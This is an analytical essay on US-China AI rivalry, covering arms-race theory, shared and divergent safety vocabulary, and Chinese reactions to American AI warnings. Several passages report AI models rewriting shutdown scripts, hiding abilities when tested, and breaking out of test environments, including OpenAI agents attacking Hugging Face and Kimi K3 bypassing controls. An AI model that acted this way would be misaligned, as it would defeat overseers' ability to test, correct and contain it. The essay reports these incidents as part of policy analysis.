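Chinese ministries could hardly have written and agreed on a response in three days, but they had known for months that an American plan was coming and could have prepared a rival one in advance. They could also have written their plan for other reasons, then changed a few lines, or the speech that introduced it, after seeing the American one. The three-day gap fits all of these explanations. Early drafts of the Chinese plan and the date when officials decided to write it would be much more informative.

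The Chinese plan was mostly about international cooperation and rules, so even if it was a response, it doesn't show that American talk made AGI a higher priority in China. Rivals don't always respond in kind. Smith gives the example of castle builders, who competed with the makers of siege equipment. A researcher who counted mentions of AGI would miss a diplomatic response, but counting every Chinese AI policy could lead them to mistake diplomacy for racing.

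### What Cold War researchers found

Researchers had better data on the Cold War, because missiles are easier to measure than attention, but they still disagreed about how much the two sides were reacting to each other.

In September 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that any nuclear build-up by one side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls this the best definition of the action-reaction idea. It also quotes McNamara's 1962 advice to President Kennedy to take the number of strategic weapons that any reasonable person would think necessary and buy twice as many. So the American build-up had a good deal to do with caution about uncertain estimates, and was not simply a response to each new Soviet weapon.

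Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, attacked the action-reaction idea in 1974 as a "portentous tautology". The charge fits any account that treats every new weapon as a reaction to an earlier one, because no evidence could refute such an account. Wohlstetter also argued that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had usually been too low, contrary to the common belief that Americans had exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built too much in response.

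The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* supports Wohlstetter on the forecasts. But it says that American analysts had failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. If so, the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to America, even though Wohlstetter was right about the American errors.

Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." In Richardson's terms, Brown thought l was close to zero and h was large. Someone who had seen only the years of American building could easily have thought the Soviet Union was reacting strongly. Research on AGI has the same problem, because American talk about AGI has mostly increased since 2024 and nobody has yet seen what China does when it falls for a year or two.

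Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) quote Brown in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. They accept that the two countries influenced each other but deny that American weapons were the main cause of Soviet ones. They also argue that American restraint sometimes encouraged the Soviet Union to build more. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Reagan, told them that McNamara's limit of 1,000 silos for America's Minuteman missiles gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to prepare for. If Perle was right, l was negative in that case, as the deterrence model predicts.

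Their book defends America's plans to modernise its nuclear weapons and relies partly on interviews with former nuclear policy officials. These officials had an obvious reason to reject the idea that America had driven the arms race. But the book also quotes an official Pentagon history that supports neither side, finding "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejecting all sweeping generalisations.

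Some of the best evidence comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with senior Soviet defence officials as the Soviet Union was collapsing. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes them. The contractor concluded that weapons manufacturers had largely determined how many missiles the country built. They delivered more weapons than the armed forces wanted and opposed cuts that would cause unemployment. This is evidence for a large h, though the Pentagon official who sponsored the study was not entirely convinced.

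The same interviews contain strong evidence for l. Nearly all the officials had thought that America was preparing to strike first, and they said the Soviet Union wanted more missiles than America because it believed America was trying to stay ahead. Satellite photographs had shown them that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected. They inferred that the missiles were meant for a first strike, because the missiles would be unlikely to survive a Soviet one.

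The two countries need not have reacted equally strongly. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to the Soviet programme. That is good evidence that k was large in those years, but weak evidence about l. Similarly, there is much clearer evidence of Americans reacting to Chinese AI models than of the Chinese state reacting to American speeches.

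### Statistical tests of arms races

Statistical studies have found few arms races that behave as Richardson expected. *Arms Race Modeling* (Majeski and Jones, 1981) tested twelve pairs of countries or alliances commonly described as being in an arms race. In most of the pairs, each side's military spending was independent of the other's. In the rest, the two sides' spending was connected, but not in the way Richardson's equations predict. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) found that some supposed rivals seemed to be racing while others set their spending independently.

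India and Pakistan were a more promising case. Smith reports evidence of a fairly stable reaction between their military budgets from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down after that, around when both countries became nuclear powers. A good estimate of l can therefore go out of date quickly, and one from before ChatGPT might be of little use for understanding China now.

A test that finds no reaction doesn't prove that two countries ignored each other, because the data may cover too few years or the researcher may have chosen the wrong measure. Smith also describes the opposite danger, that a researcher can keep trying different measures, years and equations until one confirms what they already believed. Still, reactions are hard to find even between rivals who publish military budgets, so finding one between speeches and attention to AGI will probably be harder.

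### Using software to compare policy documents

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, compared 16 American documents on AI with four Chinese national documents and 28 local ones. They counted words and used software to score the emotional tone of each document. They also looked for words that were unusually common in one document compared with the others.

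The full report of Eric Schmidt's national security commission mentions China 205 times. Of the four Chinese national documents, only a paper on technical standards mentions America. It does so eight times, usually alongside the European Union or Japan. Two of the local plans also mention America, but only when naming a medical centre in Cleveland and Utah State University.

Chinese documents can refer to America without naming it, as the 2017 plan did when it mentioned the major developed countries. A count of country names would miss such references, so these counts aren't enough to show that America reacts to China but China doesn't react to America.

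A large collection of documents can contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. Hine and Floridi found more than 400 phrases in the local plans that closely matched a 2017 national action plan, and some local governments had copied whole passages. If a researcher counted the plans as 28 separate reactions to America, most of the apparent evidence could come from a single decision in Beijing.

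Hine and Floridi also describe evidence that would not show up in a word count. In 2018 Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, sent President Trump a memo urging him to create a national AI strategy. According to the *New York Times*, Mattis argued that America was not keeping up with the plans of China and other countries. In February 2019 Trump signed an order creating an American AI initiative. Hine and Floridi caution that it is hard to prove the memo caused the order, but the memo does show a senior official using China's plans to argue that AI should get higher priority.

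Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, use a large language model to classify many more documents. They collected web pages about China from the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, covering January 2009 to February 2025, and divided them into 24,848 passages. The model identifies each statement or action in a passage, who was responsible for it and whom it concerned. It labels the subject, the motive and the attitude, which ranges from practical cooperation to practical conflict. It also records whether the government was only stating an intention, making plans or already carrying them out.

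For most of the harder labels, the model first explains its reasoning in ordinary language and then converts the answer into a code in a separate step. As a check, three doctoral students labelled 356 examples by hand. The model labelled the general attitude exactly right in 85 percent of them.

Ma and colleagues found that American economic policy towards China became much more hostile after 2017, as officials increasingly described trade and technology as threats. They also found that about 46 percent of the American statements and actions from 2017 to 2024 expressed only an intention. Labelling intentions separately could help distinguish attention from priority, because a promise to win the AI race would no longer count the same as a funded programme.

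The method still identifies reactions poorly. When a government was responding to China's cooperation with a third country, the model identified the motive only about a quarter of the time. The data also include no Chinese documents and have no separate category for AGI.

A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), argues that calling the competition an arms race helps produce one. It draws on theory and historical cases, which can make the argument plausible but can't show how large the effect is.

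None of these studies estimates l. The Cold War tests dealt with military spending, Hine and Floridi compared documents without testing for a reaction, and Ma and colleagues looked only at governments on the American side.

### What a better study would need

Researchers could apply Ma and colleagues' method to American documents and to Chinese ministries' websites and Party newspapers. Fluent Chinese readers would have to check what 通用人工智能 means in each passage. The researchers should choose which American statements to study before looking at the Chinese data, so that they couldn't pick statements that fit the answer they wanted.

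Comparing China with other countries would help separate reactions from common shocks. South Korean and French officials also saw ChatGPT, but American politicians weren't promising to beat them to AGI. If attention to AGI rose as much in South Korea and France as in China, ChatGPT would probably be enough to explain the Chinese increase. If Chinese attention repeatedly rose more than theirs after American speeches about beating China, that would be fairly good evidence that l is above zero.

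A long period in which American leaders talked less about winning but changed nothing else would be even more useful. Trump's softer words about guardrails in November 2026 don't count, because his administration tightened the chip controls that month.

Even a good study of this kind would mostly measure attention rather than priority. The best evidence about priority would be a Chinese counterpart to Mattis's memo, in which an official asked for money for AGI and cited something the Americans had said. Outsiders may wait a long time to see such a memo. The interviews with Soviet officials became public only in 2009, almost two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed.

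## Which safety terms the two countries share

American and Chinese officials increasingly use the same words for the dangers of AI. Both have warned about losing control of it and say that people must stay in charge. In September 2026 the White House announced that the two presidents had agreed on a new name for the technology. Shared words could slow the rise in each country's attention to AGI, because a government that hears its rival promise to make AI safe has a little less to fear. But they could also mislead that government if its rival means something else by "safe".

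### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). English speakers have to choose between the two, and the choice can look arbitrary. For example, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework in both languages. 安全 appears in both the committee's name and the framework's title, but the official English translation is "security" in the name and "safety" in the title.

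In China, the word 安全 also has a political meaning. Since 2014 Xi Jinping has promoted a very broad idea of national security, which puts the security of the political system first. An official responsible for AI 安全 may therefore be worrying about a faulty model, a foreign hacker or a chatbot that criticises the Party.

The latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists two very different risks under the English heading "Inherent safety risks of AI". One is that models may refuse to shut down. The other is that "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Few Americans would expect to find export controls under that heading. A Chinese official who promises to do more for AI 安全 could mean finding substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

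American officials also mix safety and security. President Biden's 2023 order called for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", while the Trump administration has mostly avoided the word "safety". Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. When American officials talk about AI security, they often mean keeping chips and models out of Chinese hands. Each government's idea of security thus includes protection from the other, so a promise to make AI more secure may not reassure anybody.

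### Comparing 44 documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked beyond vocabulary for common ground between the two countries. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government orders, technical standards, draft laws and company reports. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

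Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line. They picked out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk it described, the remedy it proposed, or both, using categories adapted from AGORA, a CSET database. Two of them then judged how far the countries agreed on each category. They called the overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if they found some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

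| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
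| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries' strong agreement is mostly that AI products should work as intended, which has little to do with AGI. Worries about AGI fall under "dangerous capabilities", where agreement is rated "moderate" despite some wide gaps between the two countries.

The Biden order called for an assessment of how much AI would help someone build a chemical weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A Chinese state think tank also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified the topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas would do better under both approaches. An American tester would also want to know how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal, which a test for forbidden content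 may never measure.

Registration is a similar case. Both governments wanted to monitor powerful AI, but they measured its power differently. The Biden order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whereas China requires companies to register algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

The comparison is also uneven. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, while almost half of the Chinese passages came from companies, so some of the differences Siddiqui and colleagues found may be between governments and companies rather than between the two countries. Many of the executive-branch passages came from the Biden order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so some of the agreement may no longer hold. Siddiqui and colleagues also settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate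 a formal measure of how consistently they had labelled the passages.

### What experts said about extreme risks

An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), came closer to AGI. Wasil and Durgin looked for public statements about the worst dangers of AI, searching first for 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") and then for the Chinese terms for existential risk and alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want). They found experts in both countries who worried about runaway self-improvement and AI escaping human control.

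One of the Chinese experts, Fang Binxing, is best known for helping to build the country's internet censorship system. He warned that AI might one day harm people to defend its own "right to survive". He evidently saw no conflict between the political and technical sides of 安全.

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged the risks, which made agreement easy to find, and they did not try to measure how common such views were. Nearly all the Chinese warnings they quoted about AI turning on people or escaping their control came from academics. The main exception was a February 2024 standard from the committee TC260, which told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the standard also mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but that the committee removed the reference from a later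 draft.

Meanwhile, scientists from the two countries had begun to write down shared terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, began in England in October 2023. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal were among the signatories of its statements. The first statement called for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and proposed "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI that crossed them.

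In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists defined the red lines. An AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power improperly, make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators about any of this. These are the best examples of safety terms that people in both countries share, because the same group agreed on both the words and the definitions, although the scientists spoke only for themselves.

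Since 2024 the two governments have moved in roughly opposite directions. In Wasil and Durgin's collection, four American senators proposed rules for extreme AI risks, and the federal AI Safety Institute wanted to lead an international network. By September 2026 the American president was calling the fear of extinction a hoax. Chinese official documents, by then, included warnings that had previously come mostly from professors.

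One of these was a revised national emergency plan, which the Party leadership and the State Council issued in February 2025. It mentions AI 安全 alongside epidemics, cyberattacks and other hazards that officials should prepare for, but doesn't describe what an AI emergency would look like. 安全 is a broad word, so the emergency could be a model that escapes from a laboratory or a faked video that starts a riot.

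### Three versions of a Chinese framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework gives a better idea of how Chinese official thinking has changed, because TC260 has revised it every year. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), already warned that AI could make it much easier for people without training to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also said that AI might eventually copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

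Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, gave these dangers more prominence and added the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Version 2.0 still described the worst case, in which AI becomes self-aware and tries to break free of human control, as a distant possibility that could not be ruled out (China Daily, 2025). China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, presumably wanted foreigners to read the framework, since it attached a bilingual text to its announcement. Geopolitechs passed that text on to English readers in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

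Self-accelerating AI is prominent in version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft it under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of speeding itself up through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what they can predict and control. They also list threats to human survival among the risks that call for prompt action.

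They now cite industry reports instead of hypothetical examples. In these reports, some models rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, some hid their abilities after detecting that they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example sounds very much like the OpenAI incident of July 2026. If it is the same incident, an American accident gave Chinese officials a new reason to worry about the technology itself, without any American politician having to mention China.

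The framework is not binding. In a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. The framework is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials are paying attention to loss of control, but weaker evidence that preventing it is a state priority.

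### Four phrases that stretch

The Chinese for "loss of control" is 失控 (*shikong*), an everyday word that drivers use for a skidding car. Version 3.0 uses it both for AI agents that misbehave and for a single warehouse robot that goes wrong. It uses slightly different words for AI escaping human control altogether. The English term is hardly more precise. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the existing definitions and proposed its own three-grade scale: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. Two officials could therefore agree to prevent loss of control but mean outcomes of very different severity.

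Engineers in both countries use "human control" to mean that somebody can interrupt the machine, and TC260's drafters make this point about models that resist shutdown. Chinese commentators also use the phrase more broadly. Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio that the two countries should manage the pace and direction of AI's development so that it always stays under human control (China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026)). On this view, human control includes governments' control over the industry. A commentary in China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) uses the slogan "controlled by humans, serving humans", but the risks it names are disinformation, leaks of personal data, bias and misuse, all of which can occur without a machine disobeying anyone.

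China and the United States nominally share the term "frontier", since both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which said that particular safety risks arise "at the frontier of AI". American documents usually use the term for the most capable models. The Biden order accordingly aimed its adversarial testing largely at big general-purpose models, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Chinese requirements applied to AI systems of all kinds. TC260 grades risks by how intelligent an AI is, where people use it and how widely. A mediocre model that ran a power grid might therefore rank high on the Chinese scale without counting as a frontier risk in America.

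"Red line" may be the most misleading of the four terms. In the International Dialogues it means something an AI must never do, but Chinese officials and journalists more often use it for things that people must not do. The state television interviewer, for example, used it for forbidden uses of open-source models. The think tank that had grouped hazardous chemicals with pornography later renamed the whole category "bottom lines/red lines". If the two governments ever promise to respect red lines in AI, they will have to specify whether the lines apply to AI systems, companies or citizens.

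### A new name for AI

The clearest case of a shared label without a shared definition is "super intelligence" (SI), a term that came from the White House. Trump had decided that "artificial" made intelligence sound "fake" and that official American documents should use "super intelligence" instead. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents".

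The Chinese list of outcomes used the ordinary word for AI, 人工智能, throughout, and the state news agency's English flash, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also used the ordinary term. When reporters asked about the difference, the foreign ministry said China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), it added that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed. The ministry politely avoided saying whether China accepted the American term, and its mention of seeking consensus implies that the two sides had not yet agreed on one.

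The new name is awkward in Chinese too. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國外交部：尊重美方"超級智能"提法* (2026) translated it as 超級智能, which is also a standard Chinese term for superintelligence in the older sense. There may not have been any "SI incidents" in that older sense yet, but a chatbot that gives bad medical advice might count as one in the White House's sense. Neither side's published wording defines "incident".

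A Chinese analyst who took the new name literally would think the American government was organised around superintelligence. The foreign ministry's answer suggests that its staff, at least, understood that this was a change of name.

### Is vague agreement worth having?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks the apparent agreement on AI safety is misleading. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI 安全. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cared about the same risks. Colville replied that they should look at what 安全 means in the standards Chinese companies must meet.

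A March 2025 standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, includes academic research and public art as possible ways to spread extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the standard. To test the results, Colville asked approved chatbots about Uyghur culture and Taiwan. One answer, from Zhipu's model, was that Taiwan had never had a "democratization process".

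This is convincing evidence that 安全 as a whole does not mean what Clark means by "safety". It is much weaker evidence that Chinese companies don't care about losing control of AI. The standard covers services that talk to the public, so its drafters were bound to focus on what chatbots say. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international concerns. A company can also censor its chatbot and still test whether the model resists shutdown. Colville wrote in 2025, before TC260 gave loss of control more prominence in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, had already argued that the Chinese idea of AI 安全 was vague enough to include such concerns, and the later versions support his view.

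Vague terms can also be useful to diplomats. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing on a relationship of "strategic stability", which each government then explained differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". It let both leaders claim a success, and Xi visited Washington that autumn. If the two sides had insisted on a definition first, they might not have reached an agreement by then.

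One side can gradually add its own meaning to a vague phrase. In May, the White House described the relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the Chinese account of the agreed wording also included "respect", which Diao explained as respect for each other's political system, path of development and core interests. Those interests include Taiwan. Something similar could happen to "human control" if one government comes to treat the phrase as approval of state control over AI companies.

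China has had to watch for this as well. On 28 September a foreign reporter told the foreign ministry that the new AI talks looked more like the narrow American approach, which concentrated on safety and warnings, than like China's broader one, which included ethics and human control. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the Americans, but he did not say whose approach had prevailed.

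Loose terms are probably good enough for deciding to meet, but not for promises that someone will have to check, where narrow terms are safer. American and Chinese engineers could test whether a model disables its own shutdown script, and would recognise the same result, without agreeing on what 安全 means. The two countries have fixed this kind of problem before. In 2008, more than four decades after China's first nuclear test, a joint group of American and Chinese scientists published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms.

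## How each side hears the other's safety warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. China's foreign ministry and the *Global Times* soon treated the American debate mainly as a move against China, even though extinction would kill Chinese people too.

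Alarm had been growing since July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development, according to a *New York Times* report that Cowhig quotes.

### "Pace the frontier"

Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay with the slogan "pace the frontier". He wanted companies and countries to cooperate in slowing improvements to the most capable models and to let in more outside observers. Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei also thought AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

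Amodei also urged Washington to tighten its chip export controls on China and crack down on Chinese distillation of American models. He later told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down. An American could see these proposals as consistent, since a longer lead would make it safer to slow down, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. A Chinese reader could easily see them as a plan to slow China down more than America.

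### From news to "fear-mongering"

The first *Global Times* report on the researchers' warnings, on 10 September, was fairly neutral. In Cowhig's translation, it included the caveat that the researchers saw no imminent high-level threat. The newspaper was much harsher about Amodei's proposal, attacking it as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a *Straits Times* headline. Two articles are thin evidence, but they suggest that the call for a slowdown, with its demands about China, caused more offence than the talk of extinction.

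Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, but he did not say that AI was safe or that people could never lose control of it.

Later that month the *Global Times* asked three Chinese experts about the American debate, in an article that Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). By then Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, had said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. The experts argued that Amodei and Johnson both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

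If both slowing down and speeding up count as containment, no American policy on AI could reassure Beijing. American hawks make the same mistake when they treat every Chinese model, strong or weak, as a reason for tighter chip controls. Ma's narrower point is better, since companies do have a strong incentive to let others slow down first. Amodei comes close to admitting the same about countries when he describes a "dilemma".

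### What the security minister feared

On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay listing six principal risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chen did not mention human extinction. His greatest concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, followed by cyberattacks that would make it easier to steal sensitive information.

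Some foreign coverage focused on the danger AI poses to the Communist Party. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) presents the essay as a warning about the Party's grip on power, which is a reasonable reading because the minister's job is to protect the regime. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues more generally that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

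Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious potential threats to China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He called for China to strengthen its AI security across the board.

When Anthropic announced that it was holding back an early version of Mythos because it considered the model too dangerous, it also told America's rivals that the model existed. A security minister would be negligent to ignore that. Chen's response is one of the clearest signs that American AI can raise official attention in Beijing. But he was reacting to what the models could do, and he asked for better defences rather than a Chinese AGI.

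### Chinese who shared the worry

Some people in the Chinese industry took the American warnings more seriously but drew different lessons from them. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke (2026), who quotes the remark in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks acceleration is the wrong answer for both countries.

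Xu probably underestimated Chinese models. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed the controls on a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Reuters report. In a recent paper, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and his co-authors warned that the behaviour of AI agents could be "untrustworthy".

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations efficiently on AI chips. He expected AI to write them as well as he could within six months to a year, and this worried him. In a blog post that went viral in September, he explained that other companies would develop their models even if he sabotaged DeepSeek's: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also feared that a few technology companies would control the best AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as wanting advanced AI to be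 open and cheap, and not trusting Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

Liu sounds much like the American researchers who feel trapped in a race, but his remedy, giving everyone the most advanced AI, is nearly the opposite of restricting access to dangerous models. Hugging Face's investigation in July of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents gave his view some support. The company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But open weights also let other people modify a model and remove its safeguards.

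Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had found it easier to agree. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio and other foreign colleagues in London in April. The participants signed a statement on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year. Either government could act on that warning without first deciding whether superintelligence is near.

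### A call to slow down in the *People's Daily*

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, proposed slowing down eight months before Amodei did. On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed his conversation about superintelligence with Peng Fei, one of its commentators.

Zeng defined AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. In English excerpts published by China Daily, he described superintelligence as more like a living being, which would be conscious and surpass people in every respect. The Chinese text (Peng and Zeng, 2026) discusses how to make such a being safe. Developers now use human feedback to teach models what people value, but Zeng doubted that this would work on superintelligence. He hoped it could develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own, though nobody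 yet knows how to make that happen.

He thought one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require international cooperation. He wanted an international body with real power to coordinate the rules. He said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into a disaster it could never recover from.

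This is close to what Amodei proposed in September, yet the Party's newspaper printed it, most likely because Zeng aimed his advice largely at other countries. Peng complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor, and Zeng said that technologically advanced developed countries had a particular duty not to develop superintelligence before there were rules. Zeng also praised China's proposal for governing AI and said nothing in favour of chip controls. A Party editor could read the conversation as criticism of the United States.

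Even so, Zeng seems sincere, since he has kept making the argument. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November, Qing Yuan gave a similar warning in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, writing that AI might threaten human survival. The journal often opens with an article by Xi Jinping. Officials read it to learn how the leadership wants them to think and talk about policy, but it can't issue orders to ministries or fund them.

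Qing Yuan treated the danger as a problem for global governance and did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs points out. The article drew heavily on Xi's speech in Shanghai that July, which recommended openness to encourage innovation, more awareness of risk so that AI stays safe and controllable, respect between civilisations, and better global governance. A government could follow all four recommendations and still develop AI as fast as it can.

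Matt Sheehan thought the warning was unusually strong for such an authoritative journal. The timing also suggests that it mattered, because Xi was due to meet President Trump three days later and AI was on the agenda. The editors may have wanted to prepare officials for an agreement with the Americans on AI risks.

Other readers take it as the journal's own view, and *Qiushi*'s earlier articles partly support this reading. In July the journal had published a commentary whose title translates as "Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool", under the pen name Wen Ping. In June its sister magazine had published a calmer essay by Yang Jianlei, which warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. Party editors had therefore published both calm and alarmed articles within half a year.

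The same warning would be much stronger evidence of a new policy if it were in a law or a State Council directive that made an agency responsible for acting on it. Such a text may eventually appear, since Sun Xiaobo, a senior Chinese diplomat, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

### Did the American warnings prompt it?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework had covered loss of control since 2024, so the September warnings can't have started this line of thought there. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. The framework's new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to a later expert commentary on the internet regulator's website.

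China had also begun writing practical rules before the American researchers spoke out. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. The regulators also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The third version of the framework, which mentions threats to human survival, came out six days after Coxon resigned, so its drafters must have done most of the work before then. By the time *Qiushi* printed its warning, the idea had been in an official Chinese document for two months.

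American events had more influence than American warnings. In a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about OpenAI's escaped models, Zhong Yan began by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

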